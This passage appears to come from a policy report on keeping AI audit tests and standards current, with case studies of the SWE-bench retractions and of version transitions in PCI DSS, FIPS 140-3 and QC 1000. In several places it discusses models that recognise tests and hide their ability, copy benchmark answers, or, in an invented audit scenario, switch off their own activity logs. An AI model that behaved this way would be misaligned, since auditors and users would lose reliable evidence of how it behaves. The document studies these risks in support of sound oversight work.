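Auditors can't repeat a test, even with a perfect record of it, if the model is no longer available. Most leading models run only on their developers' computers or those of a cloud provider, so auditors can't keep a copy. METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models on version 1.1, partly because some were no longer public. For two of the 14, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, it had run the new tasks on the old harness before the models were retired. A steward should watch for retirement announcements and test those models on any planned new version while they are still available.

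A retired grading model causes a similar problem, because nobody can mark new answers in exactly the same way, but this is easier to solve because a replacement can mark the saved answers. The auditor should have people mark a sample of answers while the old grader is still available. The replacement can then mark the same sample, and the auditor can report how often it agrees with the people and with the old grader. The auditor can avoid the problem by using an open-weight grading model, which anyone can download, and keeping a copy.

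For each test, an auditor can archive:

- the tasks, official answers and scoring program
- the harness and all its settings, packaged with the software it needs to run
- the prompts and a full transcript of every attempt, including the model's use of tools
- the score for each attempt, with the grading model's reasons
- the model's exact name, provider and test date, and which safeguards were active
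- the code that calculated the final result.

With this archive, another auditor could correct a formula, apply a different rule for cheating or check the marking for mistakes. The archive would have been enough to make METR's March correction and to calculate all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. It wouldn't show how the model would respond to a new task or a reworded prompt.

Private tasks have to stay in a sealed archive. The auditor can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them, so later reviewers can confirm the archive is unchanged. The audit contract could require the developer to keep the tested model available to auditors for a fixed period, such as two years, after withdrawing it from the public. If the developer refuses, the auditor should state in the report, "The developer may withdraw this model at any time. After that, others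 can check our scoring but cannot repeat the test."

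## Withdrawing an evaluation that no longer works as an audit test

A new version can repair a suite that has a few bad tasks. Other suites have too many faults to repair, or still run correctly but no longer give auditors any information they need. Four kinds of problem can justify withdrawing a test, and a steward has to check for each in a different way.

| Problem | How to detect it |
|---|---|
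| Saturation: the best systems score so close together, near the ceiling, that the test can't tell them apart | Compare the gaps between the top scores with the measurement error |
| Contamination: a model saw the tasks or answers during training | Ask the model to recall them, or compare its scores on tasks from before and after its training |
| Faulty tasks or graders | Have experts review a sample, including tasks that models passed |
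| Loss of relevance to the risk | Ask whether any possible result would still change a finding |

The effect of contamination on scores is hard to measure. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared scores on tasks from two coding tests. They found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between the tasks most like the models' training data and those least like it. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because tasks that resemble a lot of published code may also be easier.

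A test can lose its relevance even when its tasks have no faults. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a popular test in which a model must find one fact in a long text, although many real applications require combining several. In an audit, a test of basic hacking skills may stop mattering once every freely available model passes it.

Test recognition is a separate problem because it can affect many suites at once. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Auditors can look for this by changing details that shouldn't matter, as Transluce did with the apparent identity of the user. Replacing the suite won't help if the model recognises the new one too, so auditors also need evidence from ordinary use, such as logs.

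### Measuring saturation in 60 tests

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing models. They call a test saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that models seem able to reach. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below any real ceiling, the test has only "stagnated", and a new kind of model may pull ahead.

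They calculate a saturation index between 0 and 1 from the best score (s₁), the fifth-best score (s₅) and the number of tasks (n):

error = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / error

index = exp(−R²)

Suppose a test has 400 tasks, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%. The four-point gap is well within the error of about 10 points. R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation and at least 0.9 as very high. Of the 60 tests, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

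That total depends heavily on the formula used for the error. The usual formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few huge tests don't dominate the results. This treats a test of 400 tasks as if it had only 20. With the usual formula, the index in the example would be 0.05, which counts as low. When they tried the usual formula, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same group, although their order from least to most saturated changed little. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so some of the 29 tests may have stagnated rather than saturated. A steward could use the index to decide which tests to examine first, but shouldn't withdraw a test automatically because of it.

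The study also compared the designs of the tests.

| Feature | Association with saturation |
|---|---|
| More tasks | Less saturation |
| Greater age | More saturation: 55% of tests over five years old, against 43% of those under two, though this trend alone was not statistically significant |
| Tasks chosen or written by experts | Less saturation at similar ages |
| Private tasks | No clear difference, but only four tests were private |
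| Open-ended answers instead of multiple choice | No clear difference |
| Several languages | Less saturation, largely because these tests were newer |
| Varied wording instead of templates | No significant difference |

The advantage of more tasks is partly built into the formula, since a larger n makes the error smaller, but it is still real because a larger test can detect smaller differences. The finding on private tasks is weak evidence against secrecy because there were so few private tasks and because secrecy also protects against contamination.

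### SWE-bench, from launch to retraction

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task gives the model a bug report or feature request from an open-source program, along with a copy of the program's code. The model writes a change without seeing the tests that will grade it. To pass, the change must do what those tests require without breaking anything that worked before.

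Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 of them, three to a task. OpenAI rejected a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks, and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the faulty tasks had made the test understate the model's ability. This mattered for safety because SWE-bench was one of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model had reached a "medium" risk level for autonomy. OpenAI also warned that models had probably seen the tasks in training, since the tasks came from public websites.

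By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that the task description left out, such as a function name, and others checked for features the description never mentioned.

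The 59.4% share equals 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. (The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied the percentage to the full set.) Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. If the 82 tasks could not be solved without having seen the answers, a model that had not seen them could score at most about 84%, so the best models were already near the real maximum.

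OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so a second AI model checked the worst cases for such leaks. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to the scores.

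OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro instead. Pro has harder tasks, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that people checked the tests. Its public tasks come from code whose licences should discourage companies from training on it. OpenAI wrote that Pro was "not perfect" but seemed less contaminated.

OpenAI withdrew this recommendation in July, five months later. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. The reviewers examined only flagged tasks, so some of the other 445 may also be broken.

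The engineers' most common complaint, made about 9.4% of Pro's tasks, was that the tests were weak enough for incomplete repairs to pass. The February review was unlikely to find such faults in Verified, because it looked only at tasks that o3 often failed. A grader that accepts bad work makes a task look easy, so auditors need to review successes as well as failures.

### Checking a replacement before naming it

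OpenAI had abandoned Verified because of contamination and faulty tests, but in February it reported checking Pro only for contamination. It audited Pro's tests after telling other developers to switch to Pro.

A much smaller check would have revealed the problem. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a random sample of 50 should contain about 15 broken ones. With five engineers reviewing each task, this takes 250 reviews, compared with 1,430 for the 286 tasks engineers examined in the full audit. The estimate would be rough, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 43%, but even 17% is too high for a test that auditors are supposed to trust.

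Before naming a replacement, a steward should put it through every check that the old test failed, confirm that it measures the same risk, and do an overlap run to compare scores. Even then, a recommendation can easily go out of date. In a partly fictional sample notice in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin and colleagues advised users of the original SWE-bench to switch to SWE-bench Verified, effective November 2025. OpenAI abandoned Verified three months after that date.

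If no replacement passes, the steward should leave the place empty and tell auditors which question they can no longer answer with a test. OpenAI named no replacement for Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already replaced Pro in June with a test called DeepSWE. Some models had copied answers to Pro's tasks from the programs' version history. The switch alone raised one OpenAI system's score in Artificial Analysis's coding ranking from 65 to 76.

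This kind of copying doesn't always require withdrawing the evaluation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch deletes the later history from each program before the model starts work, so the model can't find the human solution there. Epoch also blocks internet access.

### A procedure for withdrawal

An earlier framework, *BetterBench* by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, made retirement the last of five stages in a benchmark's life but set no criteria for judging it. San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons for deprecating a benchmark, by which they mean no longer using it to evaluate current and future models:

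- saturation
- contamination
- statistical bias, for example when one answer is correct so often that a model can score well by always giving it
- many errors in the official answers
- an obsolete task
- assumptions that no longer hold
- changes in the meaning of words or labels.

They deliberately set no numerical limits, and expect experience to show how serious a problem must be to justify withdrawing a test. Their procedure has three phases. First, the steward assesses the test, consulting its developers and independent experts. It then publishes a report with the reasons, the affected version, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on past results. Finally, it posts a notice where the test originally appeared and directly contacts users whose evaluations may no longer be valid. Developers can appeal, and researchers can still get the old test for study.

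Partial deprecation removes or repairs the faulty parts of an evaluation and keeps the rest. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review of MMLU that found errors in 6.5% of all questions but in 57% of those it analysed in the virology section. Someone comparing models' general knowledge might reasonably keep most of MMLU, but an auditor who used only the virology section to judge biological risk should stop using it. Partial deprecation may also work for a contaminated evaluation if the steward can identify the leaked tasks. An evaluation whose task is obsolete should usually be withdrawn entirely.

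Several parts of this procedure have been in use for some time, sometimes since before the paper appeared.

| Part of the procedure | Use in practice |
|---|---|
| Expert assessment | OpenAI's reviews of Verified and Pro |
| Partial deprecation | The reduction of SWE-bench to 500 checked tasks in 2024; Epoch's correction of FrontierMath in 2026 |
| Published reasons | OpenAI's posts of February and July 2026 |
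| A visible warning | Epoch labels Verified "Flawed" but still runs it |
| Advice on past results, a timetable and appeals | Absent from both OpenAI posts |
| A list kept by a public authority | A proposal for the EU's AI Office; no authority took part in the SWE-bench decisions |

Without a shared list of withdrawn evaluations, a withdrawal by one organisation may have little effect on others. In June 2026, the SWE-bench website still presented Verified as a set "for reliable evaluation". Ganhotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing their coding scores in model announcements but added footnotes about memorisation.

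Developers also have an interest in whether a test is withdrawn. San Joaquin and colleagues note that companies have little reason to abandon tests on which their models do well. The Decoder pointed out that withdrawing a contaminated test could also help OpenAI, if the test made its rivals look better than they were. These are good reasons for an independent steward to decide when to withdraw a test from audits, though they don't show that OpenAI's findings were wrong.

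### Ranking models and applying an audit threshold

A test that can no longer rank the best models may still be useful to auditors. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a saturated benchmark as a possible coarse filter but an unreliable way to rank models. Suppose an auditor has to consider a model dangerous only if it scores at least 60% on a test of simple hacking tasks, and that leading models all score about 97%. The test can't rank those models, but a small model that scores 15% is still clearly below the threshold, provided the grader works and the model isn't hiding its ability.

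For the models scoring 97%, the test shows only that the auditor can't rule out danger. These models may differ greatly on harder tasks, so the auditor needs a harder test or other evidence to judge how dangerous they are. Likewise, if a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test of safe behaviour, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as 1%, and the result is even weaker evidence of how it handles other kinds of request.

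Other problems push scores up or down, and whether that is dangerous depends on what the test measures.

| Problem | Likely error in a test of dangerous ability | Likely error in a test of safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | False alarm | False reassurance |
| Grader rejects correct answers | False reassurance | False alarm |
| Grader accepts wrong answers | False alarm | False reassurance |
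| Model recognises the test | False reassurance, if it hides its ability | False reassurance, if it behaves better than usual |

A contaminated test can still rule out a dangerous ability in a weak model, since a model that fails after seeing the answers probably lacks the ability. An overly strict grader is worse for this purpose because it can fail a model that has the ability. GPT-4o, for example, would have missed a 25% threshold on the original SWE-bench but easily passed it on SWE-bench Verified. In slides about their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) describe a saturated test with known faults as the worst case, because people may wrongly believe it has settled a question.

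### Deciding what to do, including about old reports

The steward can choose among four decisions. The table is a suggestion, not a published standard.

| Decision | When it fits | Reports that relied on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, with a warning | The faults are few and too small to change a finding | They stand, with a link to the warning |
| Restrict | The test still works for one purpose, such as ruling out weak models, or after removal of the faulty tasks | Findings within that purpose stand; auditors recalculate or review the others |
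| Replace | The risk still matters and a new test has passed the checks | Auditors review findings that depended on the old test, and retest systems still in use where necessary |
| Withdraw without a replacement | The test is irrelevant, or the faults are serious and no alternative has passed | Irrelevance alone leaves old findings intact; after serious faults, auditors mark findings without other support as "no longer supported" |

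Whether past findings still hold depends on why the test failed. Saturation usually leaves them intact, because a weak model's low score means the same as it did before stronger models arrived. Contamination affects only models that could have seen the tasks, so a report on a model trained before the tasks were published can stand. Faulty tasks could affect every report that used them. When reviewing past reports, the steward should start with systems still in use and with faults that give false reassurance.

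Suppose an auditor found that a model solved 60 of 100 tasks, below a threshold of 65%. The steward later withdraws 20 tasks because their grader rejected correct answers. The model had passed only two of these, so it solved 58 of the remaining 80, or 72.5%. This reverses the auditor's conclusion, unless the threshold also has to change.

Auditors can recalculate a score only if they know which tasks are faulty. OpenAI published its judgements on individual tasks in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that it did not do so after either of the 2026 reviews. Someone who had relied on Verified or Pro could therefore learn that many tasks were broken but could not correct a score. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of such checks and, where part of the test is cleaner than the rest, a second score for that part.

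The original audit report should stay available, as retired clinical guidelines often do, with a dated note at the top. For the example above, it could read: "On 1 December 2026 the steward withdrew 20 of the tasks used in this audit. On the remaining tasks, the model scores 72.5%, above the threshold of 65%. The finding that the model lacked this ability is no longer supported." The auditor should send the same note to the developer and to anyone known to have relied on the finding, because few people reread a report after they have acted on it.

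## Fixing which version applies to an audit

If the steward withdraws a test while an audit is under way, the developer and the auditor may disagree about whether the old result still counts. By then they may know which answer favours the developer, so the law or contract governing the audit needs to settle the question in advance.

### Dated and undated references

A static reference cites one dated edition of a document, such as "Audit Manual, edition 1.2, 3 March 2026", while a dynamic reference cites whatever edition is current. With a static reference, everyone can look up the exact rule, but somebody has to amend the law or contract before a new edition applies. A dynamic reference brings each new edition into force automatically, so whoever edits the manual can change other people's legal duties.

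US federal agencies can't normally write dynamic references into their regulations. An agency needs approval from the Office of the Federal Register to make an outside document binding, and the rules on incorporation by reference (1 CFR Part 51) limit that approval to the edition submitted. To adopt a later edition, the agency has to publish a change and get approval again. A public body therefore answers for every change, but some updates never happen, and US workplace safety rules still cite some industry standards from the 1960s.

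The European Union also uses dated editions. European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request, and the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A new edition doesn't give this presumption until the Commission cites it, and the Commission usually sets a later date on which the old edition stops giving it. The AI Act relies on this system. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, which gave the Commission a strong reason to check each edition before citing it.

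Parties to a contract have more freedom. A developer and an auditor could agree to use "the edition in force on the day the audit starts". New audits would then use new editions without anyone rewriting the contract, and each audit would keep one edition from start to finish. An audit law could use the same wording where the constitution allows it, but the legislature would still be letting the steward change the law's content.

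### Publication, effect and transition

A new edition has a publication date, when people can first read it, and an effective date, when they have to follow it. A transition period may fall between the two, when either edition is acceptable. Early adoption means using the new edition before it becomes compulsory.

The payment card industry used all of these when it moved PCI DSS, its security standard for companies that handle card data, from version 3.2.1 to version 4.0. The dates below come from BDO's *PCI DSS Version 4.0 Implementation Timeline* and the PCI Security Standards Council's *Now is the time for organizations to adopt the future dated requirements* (2024).

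| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2022 | The council published version 4.0. Companies could choose either version for the next two years. |
| 31 March 2024 | The council retired version 3.2.1, and version 4.0 became compulsory. |
| June 2024 | The council issued version 4.0.1, with minor updates and clarifications. |
| 31 March 2025 | The last 51 of the 64 new requirements took effect. |

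The other 13 new requirements applied to every assessment under version 4.0 from the start. Companies had three years to prepare for most of the new work, and the council refused to move the dates.

However, the council did not settle whether the 2024 deadline applied to the start or the end of an assessment. In *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3* (2023), Sutcliffe, who led the council's work on standards, raised this question and referred companies in her slides to the payment brands or their acquirer, the bank that handles their card payments. The reason, given in another version of the slides (the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3*), is that the council writes the standard but doesn't decide who must comply with it. This division of work is reasonable, but two shops in the same position could get different answers from different banks.

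The council's other answers would also suit AI audits. The result of an assessment under the old version stayed valid for its normal period, even after that version retired. A company could pass under version 4.0 while using a supplier assessed under 3.2.1, if the supplier had finished its assessment before 3.2.1 retired and the result was still current. Otherwise many companies would have had to wait for their suppliers.

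Sutcliffe also dealt with a requirement that takes time to meet. Merchants who had to start having outside security scans did not need four passing scans before their first assessment under version 4.0. Similarly, if an AI audit manual starts requiring developers to keep a year of activity logs, an auditor can't fairly demand twelve months of logs one month later.

### A deadline without enough examiners

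The move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 was much harder. These are US government standards for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data. Laboratories test each module, and a government programme run by NIST reviews the results and issues a certificate.

According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the Secretary of Commerce approved the new standard on 22 March 2019 and it took effect that September. NIST began accepting modules for review a year later. Older certificates could remain active for five years after validation, but no later than 21 September 2026. (NIST's schedule gives the 22nd in one place.) The new standard contains a static reference to a 2012 ISO standard, so its technical requirements were already seven years old when it took effect.

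In an archived page, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020), NIST warned early on of a "significant backlog" and said it would stop accepting new modules under the old standard in September 2021. It later gave some vendors until 1 April 2022 if they had signed with a laboratory by mid-June 2021 and obtained an extension.

The final deadline came before many vendors had their new certificates. FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that approves cloud services, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing in July 2026, two months before the old certificates lapsed. It put the number of vendors with full certification at 614. FedRAMP blamed the process and gave cloud companies three choices:

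- switch to a different module that already had a certificate under the new standard
- keep the old module and record it as an open vulnerability
- install the new module before it had a certificate, and record that as an open vulnerability.

FedRAMP declined to help companies choose, and the last two options both have drawbacks. An old module may lack newer protections, while the government treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted, according to NIST's 2020 page. A company could therefore install better software and be assessed as less secure.

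NIST kept to the deadline, and *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported on 21 September that the old certificates were moving to a "historical" list. NIST still supports buying and using modules on that list for existing systems, but companies building new systems need an active certificate.

Slow review also keeps new technology out of systems that need certified software. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added methods designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025 and received its certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026 (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). In December 2026, Hurst found that only 23 of 854 certificate records under the new standard covered either of the two main quantum-resistant methods. OpenSSL's certificate applies only to a particular version in the environments the laboratory tested, so companies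 that sell products containing OpenSSL still have to test their own releases.

An AI audit steward could repeat this mistake by retiring an edition before enough auditors can use its replacement. Seven years' notice did not prevent the backlog, because vendors can't speed up a review that someone else carries out. Before setting a retirement date, the steward should estimate how many audits will be due and how many the available auditors can finish. It should also say in advance what happens to a developer that applied in time and is still waiting. For example, the old finding could stay in force for 90 days, labeled "review pending", unless the old test gave false reassurance.

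### The case for leaving a standard alone

Auditors need time to learn a standard, and audit firms build training, software and contracts around it. The IAASB promised to leave its separate standard for audits of smaller, simpler companies unrevised for at least three years so that countries and firms could adopt it. The board approved that standard in 2023, and it took effect in December 2025.

Even this promise is hard to apply. PIOB reports that the IAASB has already approved a first maintenance project and started considering which changes to copy from its main standards, including those on fraud. Preparing a revision doesn't break the promise, but PIOB's account doesn't make clear whether the three years run from approval or from the effective date, so the earliest revision could come in either late 2026 or late 2028. PIOB supports the project because people might otherwise see the simpler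 standard as inferior, but warns that frequent revisions could make auditors apply it inconsistently.

In May 2024 the PCAOB adopted QC 1000, a standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work, with an effective date of 15 December 2025. Less than four months before that date, the PCAOB postponed the standard by a year because some firms faced problems that "may be insurmountable" in the time left (PCAOB, 2025). It kept the older quality-control standards in force in the meantime and let firms adopt most of QC 1000 early.

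The delay deprived investors of a year of benefits. The *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2025) from the SEC, the US securities regulator that oversees the PCAOB, records that the board weighed this loss against the harm of incomplete or faulty implementation. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, supported more time for firms that needed it but had concerns about the delay. *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (Lynn, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the SEC's chairman pushed for the delay after hearing from the audit firms. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the QC 1000 Effective Date Extension*, a board member argued that more consultation at the start would probably have made the extension unnecessary.

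The new effective date stayed the same through the autumn of 2026, but the text changed. In September, the PCAOB removed several requirements, including one for an outside quality-control role, and cut the time that firms must keep certain records from seven years to five (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. A week later, Prickett (2026) confirmed in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* that QC 1000 would still take effect on 15 December.

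Firms that prepared early may therefore have paid to meet requirements that disappeared six weeks before the deadline. If this happens often, firms will learn to delay preparing. A steward can reduce the problem by freezing the text for a fixed period, such as three months, before it takes effect, with exceptions only for serious errors.

Long stability periods suit only some AI audit guidance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, or about ten in three years. Gomez, Buick and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour loses its value fastest, assurance about the surrounding systems more slowly, and assurance about a company's governance slowest of all. These ratings are qualitative, but they support a three-year freeze for rules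 on independence and a much shorter one for tests.

### What AI laws and agreements leave open

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed official text on these questions. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Gomez and colleagues explain that commitment 8 requires each signatory to decide who will provide assurance about its management of serious risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The signatory can choose whether employees or outsiders do this work and how it is organised.

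The Code also calls for state-of-the-art model evaluations. This works much like a dynamic reference, because what counts as state of the art changes without anyone amending the Code. It helps keep tests current, but a developer and an auditor can easily disagree about whether a three-month-old method still qualifies. The AI Act requires the EU's AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of such codes, particularly as standards emerge. Each revision will need a transition rule for audits that have already started.

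California legislators have considered regulating the people who set and apply the criteria. The spring 2025 text of one bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, leaving much of the detail to them. Such a law should specify which changes to an organisation's standards need fresh approval, because otherwise the organisation could relax them after being designated. The 2025 text of another bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. A register makes auditors easier to hold responsible, but it doesn't settle which edition they should use.

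The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so each audit contract has to name the edition of every document the auditor will apply. This includes the developer's own safety policy if the auditor is checking compliance with it. Otherwise, the developer could change a promise during the audit and pass.

### An audit overtaken by events

Suppose an auditor starts work on 1 March 2027 under a contract that holds the audit to the editions in force that day. One criterion requires the model to complete fewer than 40% of the tasks in a hacking suite. The dates, scores and versions are invented.

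| Date | Event | What governs the audit | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The audit starts | Manual 2.0 and suite 1.1 | Records both versions in the contract |
| 12 April | The steward replaces suite 1.1 with suite 2.0 | Still suite 1.1, unless the old suite was faulty | Finds out why it was replaced and runs both if possible |
| 10 May | Researchers show that some AI agents can switch off their own activity logs | Still manual 2.0, which has no rule about this | Tells the developer, checks the model and reviews any finding that relied on the logs |
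| 30 June | The auditor publishes the report | Manual 2.0 and suite 1.1 | Reports the agreed result and everything relevant found since |

The model scores 34% on suite 1.1 and 47% on suite 2.0. If the steward changed the suite only to include newer attacks, the model has met the agreed criterion. The 47% doesn't prove that the model would fail a new audit, because the steward may need to set a different limit for the new tasks. The auditor should still publish the 47% score.

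The answer changes if the steward withdrew suite 1.1 because its grader rejected correct answers. The true score could then be above 40%, so the auditor can't honestly report a pass. The contract fixes the criterion, but a score from a faulty grader isn't good evidence of whether it was met. The auditor should recalculate the score without the faulty tasks, use suite 2.0 if the steward has set a limit for it, or report that the question remains open.

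After the risk announced in May, the auditor first has to find out whether this model can switch off its logs, even though no criterion mentions it. The auditor also has to review earlier conclusions. If the logs were the main evidence that the model had never gone outside its permissions, that finding may no longer hold. International standards similarly require financial auditors to look for relevant events up to the date of their report.

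In this example, a short check finds that the model switches off its logs in three of 40 attempts. The report could state:

"We applied manual 2.0 and suite 1.1, the versions in force on 1 March 2027. The model scored 34%, below the limit of 40%. On 12 April the steward replaced the suite to add newer attacks. The model scored 47% on suite 2.0, which has no limit yet. After researchers announced a new risk on 10 May, we found that the model could switch off its activity logs. Manual 2.0 has no criterion for this. We can no longer confirm that the model stayed within its permissions during our tests. We told the developer on 17 May and have not tested its other monitoring."

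If the developer refuses to allow the extra work, the auditor should state this in the report. The contract can make a refusal less likely by reserving perhaps a tenth of the audit days for new risks.

### Fairness to the developer and to users

A fixed edition lets a developer prepare for the audit and know what a failure means, and it prevents the auditor from picking a stricter test after seeing the first results. This matters most when a failure has legal consequences, such as a fine or a ban on release.

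But people who use the report care about the model they are about to rely on, and they gain little from knowing that it passed a test the steward has since replaced. A fixed edition also lets developers avoid new criteria. If a steward announces in February that a harder suite will take effect in April, a developer can sign a contract in March and keep the old one. The steward could limit this by letting auditors use an old edition only if testing starts before the new one takes effect and the report appears within four months. A longer audit would probably describe a model the developer had already replaced.

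The fairest arrangement is probably to base the formal verdict on the agreed edition and publish newer results beside it. Developers may object that journalists will report the 47% as a failure. Some journalists probably will, but the auditor can reduce the harm by explaining how the suites differ and giving the developer a week to reply before publication. Leaving the figure out would be worse, because users can't discover it themselves.

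Serious risks justify a stronger rule. If an auditor learns that a model may cause severe harm, waiting for the next edition spares the developer a surprise but endangers people who never agreed to the contract. The auditor should tell the developer immediately and, if the danger is urgent, any authority that the law or contract names. The auditor can still report that the model met every agreed criterion, but should include the warning on the same page as that verdict.

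## Measuring whether revision keeps pace with AI systems

An auditor who learns of a new risk during an audit can add a warning to the report, but auditors elsewhere still use the old manual. The number of audits that miss the risk depends on how long the steward takes to change the manual and how long auditors take to adopt the change.

### The five parts of the delay

The delay from a new finding to its use in audits is the sum of five parts:

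- detection, until the steward knows about the finding
- assessment, until the steward decides whether the guidance has to change
- drafting, until a text is ready for approval
- approval, until the steward publishes the text
- adoption, until auditors use it.

Publishing at fixed intervals adds waiting time. Suppose the steward releases an edition every T months and needs L months to assess, draft and approve the changes for each one. A finding that arrives just before the cut-off for an edition waits L months. A finding that arrives just after the cut-off misses that edition and waits almost L + T. If findings arrive evenly over time, the average wait before publication is:

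L + T/2

If a manual has a new edition every three months and each finding takes two months to process, a finding is published after an average of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 months, and after five months at most. If the steward also takes a month to learn of a finding and auditors take two months to adopt a new edition, the total delay averages 6.5 months.

Monthly editions would cut that delay by one month, and so would halving the processing time. Moving from monthly to weekly editions would save less than two more weeks, because the release schedule would by then cause almost none of the delay.

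The formula assumes that the steward can finish the work for each edition on time. At the US National Vulnerability Database, submissions grew faster than analysts could handle them. When that happens, L gets longer with every edition, even if the editions come out on schedule.

### Revision speeds in other fields

The other fields publish many figures on how fast they revise guidance, but these measure different parts of the delay. The longest interval in the table, from 2012 to 2025, is between the second and third revisions of NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*).

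| Guidance | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| NICE's COVID-19 guidelines | 29 days on average | From the decision to update to publication |
| WHO's first advice on remdesivir | 36 days | From the main trial's preprint to the recommendation; one case |
| MITRE's ATLAS | 1 month | Between releases |
| MITRE's ATT&CK | 6 months | Between major releases |
| OWASP's Top 10 for language models | 1–2 years | Between the years of its editions |
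| PCAOB alerts | 81 and 132 days | From a bankruptcy, or a major news story, to the alert; two cases |
| METR's time-horizon suite | 10 months | From the first version to version 1.1 |
| IAASB guides on AI tools | 11 months | From the decision to write guidance to the first guide |
| IAASB narrow amendment | 12–18 months | Usual length of the standard-setting phase |
| IAASB new or broadly revised standard | 2–4 years | Usual length of a project |
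| NIST's incident guide | 13 years | Between the second and third revisions |

NICE's 29 days cover drafting and approval, while the month for ATLAS is the interval T, which excludes the work done before each release, so the similar figures don't mean that the two are equally fast. WHO's 36 days cover more of the process, but only for one decision about a trial that WHO had run itself. None of the figures includes adoption.

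The table still shows that advice a small group can approve usually takes weeks or months, while rules that need public consultation take years.

### How much AI systems change in that time

Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, though estimates vary with the starting year and the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported a slower rate in December 2025. It said the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a doubling about every eight months for cyber tasks. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the rate had increased and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

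Some of this variation comes from the tests. METR's doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on its older set of tasks, rather than 89. AISI also found that letting AI agents use more computing power changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

The table shows how much time horizons would grow over four periods at three different rates.

| Time that passes | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
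|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 18 months | 64 times | 23 times | 4.8 times |
| 36 months | 4,096 times | 512 times | 23 times |

The 36-month figures are arithmetic, not forecasts. Even specialists have trouble forecasting over much shorter periods. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that forecasts made only a month earlier felt much too conservative.

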